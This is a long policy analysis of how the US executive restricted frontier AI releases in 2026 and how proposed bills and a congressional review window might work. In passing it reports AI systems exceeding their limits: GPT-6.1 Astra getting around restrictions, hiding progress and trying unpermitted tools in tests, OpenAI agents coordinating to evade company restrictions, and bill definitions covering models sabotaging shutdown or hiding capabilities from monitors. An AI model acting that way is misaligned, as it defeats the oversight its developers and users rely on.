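The framework required by the executive order was due on August 1. On August 4 the White House went through it with staff from leading AI companies. AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework, so the public knows only what people briefed on it told reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detail:

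- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models.
- During a 30-day review, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
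- The government wants models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The limit on employees means that a 30-day review could slow a company's research as well as its sales. Developers use their unreleased models for their own work, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI ignored, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

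Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds, since review before release matters most for models that can't be recalled. The administration may have had practical reasons for leaving them out. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But some American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

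Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

The administration has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking tests secret, since a detailed benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and thinks reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. But she points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its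 assessment methods classified. The same approach would let a developer know in advance whether a model needed review. She also notes that about 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, with no published criteria for choosing them.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

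### What Congress learned and did

There is no public sign that the executive branch formally notified Congress of either restriction. The Commerce Department sends "is informed" letters privately, and a request to a company leaves even less of a record. Most members probably learned about the Fable 5 restriction from Anthropic's statement and about the GPT-5.6 restriction from the press.

Some senior members of Congress knew more about the technology. saanyaojha's *The AI Kill Switch* relays a report in The Economist that the head of the NSA told Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. The report doesn't make clear whether this was a working network or, more likely, a controlled test. Such briefings resemble the confidential previews of arms sales that committee leaders get, but those previews come before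 the executive makes its decision final. Nothing suggests that Warner or anyone else in Congress got a preview before the government restricted Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

The Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief for members of Congress, on July 9, the day GPT-5.6 became public. The brief noted that the executive order did not define the models it covered, and that the voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing by law. The brief was useful for writing a statute but came too late to affect either release.

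Members of Congress did little else in public during the two restrictions. On June 16 the Brennan Center described Congress as "missing in action". In August the Center for American Progress was still calling for hearings on both cases after the summer recess. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the secret framework by arguing that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The senators' letter also concerned the framework, which the administration completed a month after both models were back on the market.

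The speed of events explains part of this. Thirteen days is a short time to organize a hearing on a classified subject, and members had no guaranteed notice, deadline or vote to plan around. But Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use the model, so its withdrawal was easy to notice. Many Republicans may also have been reluctant to question their own president's decision.

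### The dispute over de facto licensing

The administration denies that it licenses AI models. After Axios reported that OpenAI had received permission, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, testing and meetings are voluntary, and the June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the June 2 order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. Sacks describes the Fable 5 order as an emergency response to a company that would not fix a dangerous flaw, which is consistent with the administration's denial.

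Critics with very different politics dispute that the review is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the executive order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October piece in Lawfare, argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together did. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market, which Conner regards as an implicit threat to every other developer.

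Conner also worries about favoritism. A president could give early access to one party's national committee but not the other's, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company his family has invested in. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical.

The suspicion of favoritism comes largely from the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June 12 order. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic".

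The request to OpenAI weakened that theory. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the request as evidence of an industry-wide policy. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic got a legal order and lost all of its customers. If Sacks is right that Anthropic first refused a request, the refusal could explain the difference without a grudge.

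The White House official was right that no law required OpenAI to get permission. The denial doesn't hold for Anthropic, because the June 12 letter imposed a license requirement that kept Fable 5 from everyone for 19 days. The legal distinction probably made little practical difference to OpenAI, because refusing would have risked a similar letter. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. Whether it also describes the system since August is harder to judge because the framework is secret.

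The two cases also show how limited legal protection was in practice. The Commerce Department's controls stayed in force until the department chose to lift them. Before the Fable 5 order, Just Security had argued that courts would immediately stop any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute, but the department could cite a statute, though it fitted badly.

The critics want different remedies. Thierer objects to licensing itself, while *Transformer* says a licensing regime may be necessary but calls the government's approach "the worst version of one". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Altman accepts government testing if it is "understandable, fair and quick". Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set the standards and the process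 if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Conner would add access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction.

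## What the frontier AI bills would let Congress decide

Congress had no formal role in restricting Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, and the main frontier AI bills would change that only slightly. They would give the executive branch clearer legal powers over models, and most would give Congress little more than reports.

The oldest of the five main bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Three more date from July 2026. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked with Lori Trahan on the House's *FRONTIER Act*. Mark Warner wrote the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled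 the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| Bill | Who could stop a model | On what finding | For how long | What Congress would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | None | Until the developer takes part | A vote on any new definition of covered systems, renewal after seven years, reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | A report |
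| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Notice within three days, reports twice a year |
| Warner's bill | Nobody, if the National Security Agency (NSA) has had access for 21 days | None | 21 days before release | Nothing in the provisions on releases |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department, under a ban set by law | The model is superintelligent, has a banned trait or lacks approval | Permanently, or until the department approves it | No role in the sponsors' summary |

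A search of these bills on December 5, 2026 found no period in which Congress could disapprove a model release, though other bills may contain one. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act includes such a period for chips but not for models. One likely reason is that there must be an executive decision for Congress to disapprove. An arms sale requires a letter of offer or an export license from the government, but no law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

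### Tests that don't decide a release

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing so, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Deployment includes publishing open weights, which the administration's framework leaves out.

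The department would test for loss of control, deception and use by foreign adversaries, among other dangers, and send the developer a report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test. The energy secretary's main leverage would be the power to request material. The bill puts no limit on such requests and no deadline on the tests, so a determined official could probably delay a release by repeatedly requesting more.

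Congress would decide which systems the program covers. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Congress declined to require this kind of approval for arms sales in 1986.

If Congress did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶ operations. If developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power, the secretary could not bring those systems into the program without Congress's approval. The bill gives the approving resolution no fast procedure, so 41 senators could block the change. By blocking an increase, they could also keep harmless systems in the program if computing became so cheap that many of them crossed the threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold but lets a Commerce Department official raise it by regulation, though not lower it.

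The Risk Evaluation Act would also require the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment and to update it every year. The program would have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalizing its development. The sponsors say they want Congress to have test data before it chooses a system of regulation, so the bill leaves open who should eventually be able to stop a model.

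Warner's bill comes closest to a review window for releases, but the NSA would do the reviewing. A developer would have to give the agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it commercially. Executive Order 14409 already invites developers to provide access for up to 30 days, and Warner's bill would make access compulsory. A developer that released a model without providing access would have a week to withdraw it and give the NSA access before facing a penalty of at least $100,000 a day.

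The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. A developer that gave access on time could therefore release its model on day 21, whatever the agency had found. The NSA might still persuade a developer to wait, as officials did with OpenAI, but it would have to rely on the developer's goodwill or another law.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts

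The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of a few listed causes, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available or a model evading its developer's control. The secretary could restrict the developer's own use of the model as well as its release.

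An order would go through these stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
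3. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one by making a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Courts could hear constitutional claims during the provisional stage but could not otherwise review the order until it became final. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so under this procedure it could have begun and ended without ordinary court review.

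Under the bill, Congress would get better information than it got in June. The secretary would have to send four committees a copy of any order, with the reasons for it, within three days. For Fable 5, that deadline would have been June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter. The committees would also get notice when an order ended, and a report every six months. Congress could still hold hearings or pass an ordinary law, but the bill gives it no part in the decision and guarantees no vote on an order or its renewal.

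Another clause might restrain the executive more than these reports would. It would make the emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. The clause would stop the Commerce Department from using export law for that purpose, but an official could try to avoid it by citing a lesser danger.

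The order against Fable 5 might not have met the bill's standard. Anthropic found that weaker models could write the same exploit code, which would have made it hard to show that Fable 5 offered help that people could not get elsewhere.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues for such a statute on the grounds that officials were caught by surprise in June, fell back on laws not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. Bullock complained that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

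Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to cut off access to a model or shut it down after finding that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

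The Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to a case like Fable 5, because officials feared that people would misuse the model, and nothing suggests that it had escaped anyone's control. The Act would also be of little use against a dangerous unreleased model, unless the model had already caused an incident inside the company developing it.

A shutdown order under Lieu's bill would have no end date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress would receive a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no other role.

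Congress would have somewhat more control over the general rules. Both bills require departments to write regulations, and Congress could use the Congressional Review Act to cancel one whose definitions were too broad or too narrow. The Act probably would not cover an order against a single developer, because it excludes rules that apply only to a particular party.

### Approval by a new department

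The Sanders-Casar bill would let an agency block a model before release without having to prove an emergency. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

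The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites a security incident disclosed in July in which AI agents at OpenAI coordinated to get around the company's restrictions.

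The ban might cover models already in use, because it extends to any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said current models could do this. If that reading is right, the department presumably could not approve the leading models until their developers removed the trait.

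Congress would make the main decision by passing the bill, and the department would make the later ones. The department would end the pause by issuing rules, so a slow department could prolong it, and a president who wanted quick releases could push for lenient rules. Sanders's earlier bill on data centers, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to committee in March, would instead halt construction until Congress enacted a law to protect the public from AI.

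Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the superintelligence bill faced long odds in the current Congress, with Republicans in control, and that even milder AI rules had struggled to win agreement. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

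### The proposal to let Congress lift a restriction

The Center for American Progress wants the executive to have a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Any restriction would require public disclosure and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whichever law the executive relied on and would protect open models too.

Congress can use the arms sales window to block a sale the president has allowed, but an override would only let it lift a restriction the executive had already imposed. Members who thought a model was too dangerous to release could not use an override to stop it.

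The Center for American Progress worries that a president could abuse the power to restrict releases. An administration could favor some companies over others, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. Disclosure would make such a demand harder to hide. An override would let Congress act even if a court found the restriction lawful.

The proposal does not include a voting procedure, though the procedure would largely determine how useful the override was. After *Chadha*, Congress could lift a restriction only by passing a law, and the president who had imposed the restriction would probably veto that law. Congress faces the same obstacle when it tries to block an arms sale.

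The politics might be more favorable to an override, though. Opponents of an arms sale usually have the manufacturer and the buyer against them, while a restricted AI developer would lobby for the override, probably with help from its customers. But members would still need to know why the executive had acted, which could be difficult if the evidence was classified or came from a competitor.

### Disapproval, approval and expiry

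Congress could take part in these decisions in three ways. The table shows what would happen if it did not act, which has been the most common outcome for arms sales.

| | Disapproval | Approval | Expiring order |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The executive's decision stands | The decision never takes effect | The restriction ends |
| Who gains when the decision allows a release | The developer | Opponents of the release | Does not apply |
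| Who gains when the decision restricts a model | The executive | The developer | The developer |
| Senators who can defeat action by Congress | 34, by sustaining a veto | 41, by filibuster | 41, by filibuster |
| Example | Arms sales | New definitions in the Risk Evaluation Act | None of the five bills |

The vote counts are based on full attendance and a fast Senate procedure for disapproval but not for the other two designs. If those designs also had a fast procedure, the Senate would need only a simple majority to approve a decision or extend an order, but the House would still have to agree.

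Khawam makes the strongest case for a disapproval procedure, preferring review to fixed bans because officials can adjust each decision as the threat changes. This reasoning applies even more to models than to chips, since a model's dangers depend on safeguards its developer can change within days. Members of Congress who have used the procedure and lost have objected to it. After the Saudi missile vote in 1986, Mel Levine wanted a law that would let a majority block a sale more easily. A majority would have the same difficulty blocking a model's release whenever the president supported it.

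Requiring congressional approval would solve Levine's problem, because a release could not go ahead until Congress agreed to it. Casar defends approval by a department rather than by Congress, and argues that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry." His argument supports having someone other than the developer decide, but not necessarily Congress, since other industries generally get permission from agencies with specialist staff.

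The House Judiciary Committee made what is still the best case against legislative approval, based on its experience of voting on deportations in the late 1940s. Even with few frontier releases, Congress would have to pass a law for each one while the developer waited. A few senators could also delay a harmless model to win something unrelated, as lawmakers have done with arms sales. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids most of these problems by requiring approval only for a change in the definition.

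An expiring order would suit emergencies better, because the executive could act at once but would need Congress's agreement to keep a restriction in place for long. The Center for American Progress supports a time limit because it does not want any president to have sole control over releases. Expiry would serve that aim better than an override, since a president would have to persuade both chambers to extend a restriction, but under an override rule would need only a third of one chamber to sustain it.

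The FRONTIER Act already has much of what a legislative review window needs, since its orders lapse after a set number of days. But the secretary can renew them without asking Congress. If the bill allowed one renewal and required a law for any further extension, the executive would have up to 225 days to persuade Congress, and a restriction could not become permanent because Congress failed to act.

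Sanders's argument for an open-ended pause is also the best argument against letting orders expire. He says it is irresponsible to let companies move forward when their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. If an order expired, a dangerous model could return to the market without being fixed, just because Congress was in recess or 41 senators objected. The developer would also have a reason to wait for the deadline instead of making costly changes.

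A vote to extend an order would also raise a constitutional question. A law keeping one company's model off the market could face the objection Justice Powell raised in *Chadha*, that legislators were acting like a court, especially if members relied on evidence the company had not seen. Congress could reduce that risk by voting after the hearing that the FRONTIER Act provides and with access to the secretary's written findings.

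## A 30-day window for model releases, worked through

The five main frontier AI bills contain no review window for model releases, so the statute below is only an illustration. It follows section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act closely:

1. A developer needs a clearance from the commerce secretary before it gives anyone outside the company access to a covered frontier model or publishes the model's weights.
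2. Once the secretary has decided to grant a clearance, the secretary notifies one committee in each chamber and waits 30 calendar days.
3. The clearance never takes effect if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it in that time.
4. In the Senate, the committee has ten days before any senator can move to discharge it, and debate on the resolution lasts ten hours at most. In the House, a resolution gets priority only if the committee reports it.
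5. The secretary can skip the wait by declaring an emergency.

### What would need a clearance

The first item is the largest change to current law because an AI developer, unlike an arms exporter, decides alone whether to release its product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but according to *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), it shelved the model shortly before its September 29 conference. The model had missed two of OpenAI's own safety thresholds, for staying within its authorization and for telling users clearly what it had done. In tests where the normal route was closed, it tended to get around restrictions, hide its progress and try tools it had no permission to use. OpenAI could instead have lowered the thresholds and released the model. So Congress would first have to create a licensing system, which is a much bigger step than adding a 30-day wait to an existing one.

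The illustration covers only access from outside the company. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a system in which a developer makes its safety case before development begins. It cites drug regulation, which follows a product from early research to market, and nuclear power, where a builder needs one permit to construct a reactor and a separate license to run it. An early trigger would apply to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before employees relied on it. Congress would have almost nothing to judge, though, because an untrained model has no test results. A 30-day pause on internal use would also delay research. But if the statute leaves out internal use, it doesn't reach a developer's strongest models until the developer decides to sell them.

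Updates are harder to handle for AI models than for arms sales. Under section 36, a large enough upgrade to an arms sale needs a new notice. The Congressional Research Service notes that in February 2025 the State Department used this upgrade procedure to add 10,000 artillery shells to a sale to Israel that Antony Blinken had put through under an emergency waiver 14 months earlier. AI models change much faster. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI thought some early reviewers had missed improvements it made at the last minute. A notice sent 30 days before the launch would have described a somewhat different model.

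Developers would put off safety fixes if every change restarted the 30-day window, but if no change did, a developer could get clearance for a modest model and then upgrade it. Mark and Scher describe a partial answer from aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft's design once and then let the maker produce copies. A similar rule for models could require a new notice when an update raises the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities or loosens its safeguards. Under that rule, the stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June would not have needed a new notice.

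Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders on September 30 and to paying customers generally on October 13, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese weekly summary of AI news. Under the 30-day window illustrated here, the defenders would have had to wait 30 days and would have lost their head start. If the law required clearance only for the general release, the window could have run during the limited stage, and the general release would have come on October 30, 17 days later than it did. That version seems better, provided the law caps the number of users in the limited stage, because otherwise a developer could call almost any launch "limited".

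### The calendar

Suppose the secretary had notified Congress on Monday, November 9, 2026, and a senator had introduced a resolution against the clearance the next day. The table gives a very fast schedule.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, November 9 | The secretary notifies Congress |
| 1 | Tuesday, November 10 | A senator introduces the resolution |
| 11 | Friday, November 20 | The committee's ten days are over, and the Senate discharges it |
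| 14 | Monday, November 23 | The Senate passes the resolution |
| 15 | Tuesday, November 24 | The House passes the same text |
| 16 | Wednesday, November 25 | The resolution reaches the president |
| 28 | Monday, December 7 | The president's ten days end with a veto |
| 29 | Tuesday, December 8 | The Senate overrides |
| 30 | Wednesday, December 9 | The House overrides, and the window closes |

The last day for Congress to act depends on the president. A president who wants to sign the resolution can do so within hours, so both chambers could pass it as late as day 30. If the president does nothing, the resolution becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is in session. The ten days ending on December 9 would have begun on Saturday, November 28, so the resolution would have had to reach the president by Friday, November 27, which was day 18. Ten days without Sundays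 span 11 or 12 calendar days, so the deadline is day 18 or 19, depending on the day of the week.

A president who opposes the resolution can wait all ten days before vetoing it. If each chamber takes one day to override, the president must have the resolution by November 25, day 16. The schedule in the table meets that deadline with no day to spare, and it requires the House to vote two days before Thanksgiving. By comparison, the 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted 19 days and about 12 days, respectively.

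Several details in the arms sales procedure could use up more time. According to the Congressional Research Service, House members can offer amendments when the House takes up a reported resolution under the Act's own rules, and a changed text would have to go back to the Senate. Recesses are a bigger problem. The Senate committee's ten days exclude certain adjournments but the 30-day window doesn't, so a recess can stop the committee's clock while the window keeps running. The starting date is also uncertain, because the Senate appears to count from the day the notice is printed in the Congressional Record. A new statute should set one starting date for everyone, since a single day could decide whether an override is possible.

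Missing the deadline would also matter more than it does for weapons that are years from delivery, because a developer with a finished model could release it on December 10.

### Six windows at once

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released at least eight models to the public in October and November 2026. The table assumes that each developer gave notice on the day it actually released the model. If the developers had instead given notice a month earlier to keep their launch dates, every window would start and end a month earlier, and the windows would overlap just as much.

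| Public release | Model | Developer | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | November 6 |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | November 12 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | December 9 |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | December 10 |
| November 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | December 12 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | December 17 |
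| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | December 17 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | December 18 |

*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) covers the first release, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) dates Fable 5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced three of Google's models in nine days. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date for both OpenAI models. The table leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out sometime that fall, and the five Anthropic and OpenAI models that *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) covered at the end of September. The windows for those five would have run into October.

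Six windows would have been open at once from November 18 to December 9. If senators had contested all six and used all the time the procedure allows, the discharge motions and debates would have taken 66 hours. The two October windows would have run largely during the midterm campaign, when members are usually away from Washington.

Most arms sales draw no resolution, though, and most model releases probably wouldn't either. The number of notices also looks manageable, since eight models in two months is 48 a year and the House's arms sales task force counted 123 notified sales in 2023. But the committees have reviewed arms sales for 50 years, often of weapons they have seen before, and they usually get a confidential preview. With models, the same staff would have to read six new technical files in three weeks.

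Congress could shorten the list by covering only the most capable models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Neon third on its index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 and one point ahead of Carbon. Covering only those four would still leave four windows open at once. The capability cutoff would also be hard to defend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model and Sol as the model for everyday work, but Rojas reports that Sol nearly matches Astra on a demanding coding test.

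Frequent releases weaken a resolution in another way. Google opened Carbon to the public on November 10 and released the slightly better Neon eight days later. If Congress had spent a month blocking Carbon, Google could have asked for clearance to release Neon. The Congressional Review Act's ban on issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" might help, but courts already disagree about what that phrase means for regulations, and two models with similar scores may differ in everything else.

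Foreign developers would be outside the system. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4, when Argon would still have had eight days to wait. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent. Congress could restrict American companies that host the model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights or attackers from downloading them.

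A delay therefore does little about dangers that open models already pose. It can still help with abilities that only the best closed models have, by giving defenders a month to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. That advantage lasts only until open models catch up, and the jump from 33 to 81 percent in one generation suggests that may not take long. Customers might also turn to Kimi while they wait for an American model.

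However, holding back an American release might slow some foreign ones too, because rivals can't copy answers from a model they can't yet use. OpenAI said in the fall that it had blocked an organized effort to extract its models' reasoning for use in training, and that it suspected people connected with Moonshot, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース13選* (2026). Relying on this slowdown would be unwise, since most of Moonshot's progress may come from its own work.

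### What members would need to know

Google published a safety report on Argon on the day of its general release. According to FORSMILE, the model completed all 12 of Google's simulated cyberattacks, while the previous generation had completed five. A member of Congress would find this alarming but couldn't decide from it whether to block the model. The result came from Google's own tests, and it doesn't show what an attacker could already do with other models, which was the main question in the dispute over Fable 5. Under a review window, Congress would also need the report a month before release.

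A useful notice would contain at least:

- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, with the model's safeguards on and off, beside the results for the best models already available, including open ones;
- the model's score on the government's classified hacking benchmark, for members and cleared staff;
- a report by an independent evaluator that neither the developer nor the secretary can edit;
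- any safety incidents during testing and internal use.

Developers already produce some of this. Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI disclosed nine incidents of misaligned behavior in September, and FORSMILE says that Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as employees. Internal results matter most, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI postponed the model because of evidence from its own tests, before any customer could have noticed a problem.

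Test scores also reveal little about some kinds of failure. Keverenge reports that GPT-6.2 had impressive benchmark results, but early users complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, ended tasks too soon and gave confusing answers. Those were mostly quality problems rather than safety problems, but a committee that relied only on scores would have missed them.

Congress has very little capacity to check such evidence itself. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service writes briefs on AI policy, but neither is known to test frontier models. The government's testers at CAISI and the NSA work for the executive branch, and in this example CAISI would report to the official who had just decided to grant the clearance. The executive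 also writes all the assessments for arms sales, but a senator can ask retired officers or outside analysts about a well-known missile, while few outsiders can say anything reliable about an unreleased model.

The cheapest improvement would be to give a few cleared staff members and an outside evaluator under contract to Congress access to the model itself during the window. They could not repeat months of testing in 30 days, but they could check a developer's most important claims, such as whether weaker models can do the same things. Anthropic tested that fairly quickly in June.

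### What Congress could undo later

The review window is rarely Congress's last chance to stop an arms sale. Models differ from weapons, and from each other, in this respect.

| | Arms sale | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last chance to stop it | Delivery, often years after the notice | None, as long as the developer runs the servers | The first download |
| What a later law can do | Block whatever is undelivered | Order the developer to withdraw the model | Restrict American hosts and users |
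| What remains afterward | Weapons already delivered | Saved answers, and any models trained on them | Every copy |
| Who pays for a late change | Possibly the US government, for breach of contract | The developer and its customers | Mostly American users, who lose access |

A hosted model is easier to take back than a weapon, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Some harm would remain, because an attacker could have used the model before the withdrawal and kept the results. Even so, the case for a long wait before every hosted release is fairly weak. Congress could let such models out sooner and still be able to withdraw them, although doing so would require a new law and probably a president willing to sign it.

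For a model with open weights, the window is the only chance to act before copies spread beyond the developer's control. Two American developers released such models in October, according to FORSMILE. Meta published Muse Spark Open on October 15 in a repository that requires approval to download, and Reflection released Beam the next day under a license that lets anyone copy and modify it. Meta can choose the first recipients but can't stop them from passing the files on. If both models were powerful enough to be covered, a window would make much more sense for them than for Hydrogen or Haiku, which Google and Anthropic can switch off. The Trump administration's framework reportedly takes the opposite approach.

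### A law against one company's model

The 30-day window would face two constitutional objections: that it restricts speech, and that it punishes a company without a trial. The first has a precedent under the arms sales law, the Arms Export Control Act. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but rules under the Act required a license. He argued that this was a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it takes place, and a federal district court agreed.

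That case never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher read it as protecting code that people use to communicate with each other. By that reasoning, the algorithms for training a model are probably protected, since engineers read and discuss them, but the weights are probably not, because they are billions of numbers that only a machine can use. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect the text that people create with a model. A developer could therefore argue that blocking its model restricts its customers' speech, even if publishing weights is not speech. The Supreme Court has not settled either question.

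If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing system can still be lawful. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The secretary's part of the illustration could meet all four. Congress's part meets them poorly, because members can vote against a clearance for any reason without stating it. An enacted resolution is a law rather than a licensing decision, so a court might not apply the safeguards to it. But the court would still consider the law's purpose and whether it restricted more than necessary.

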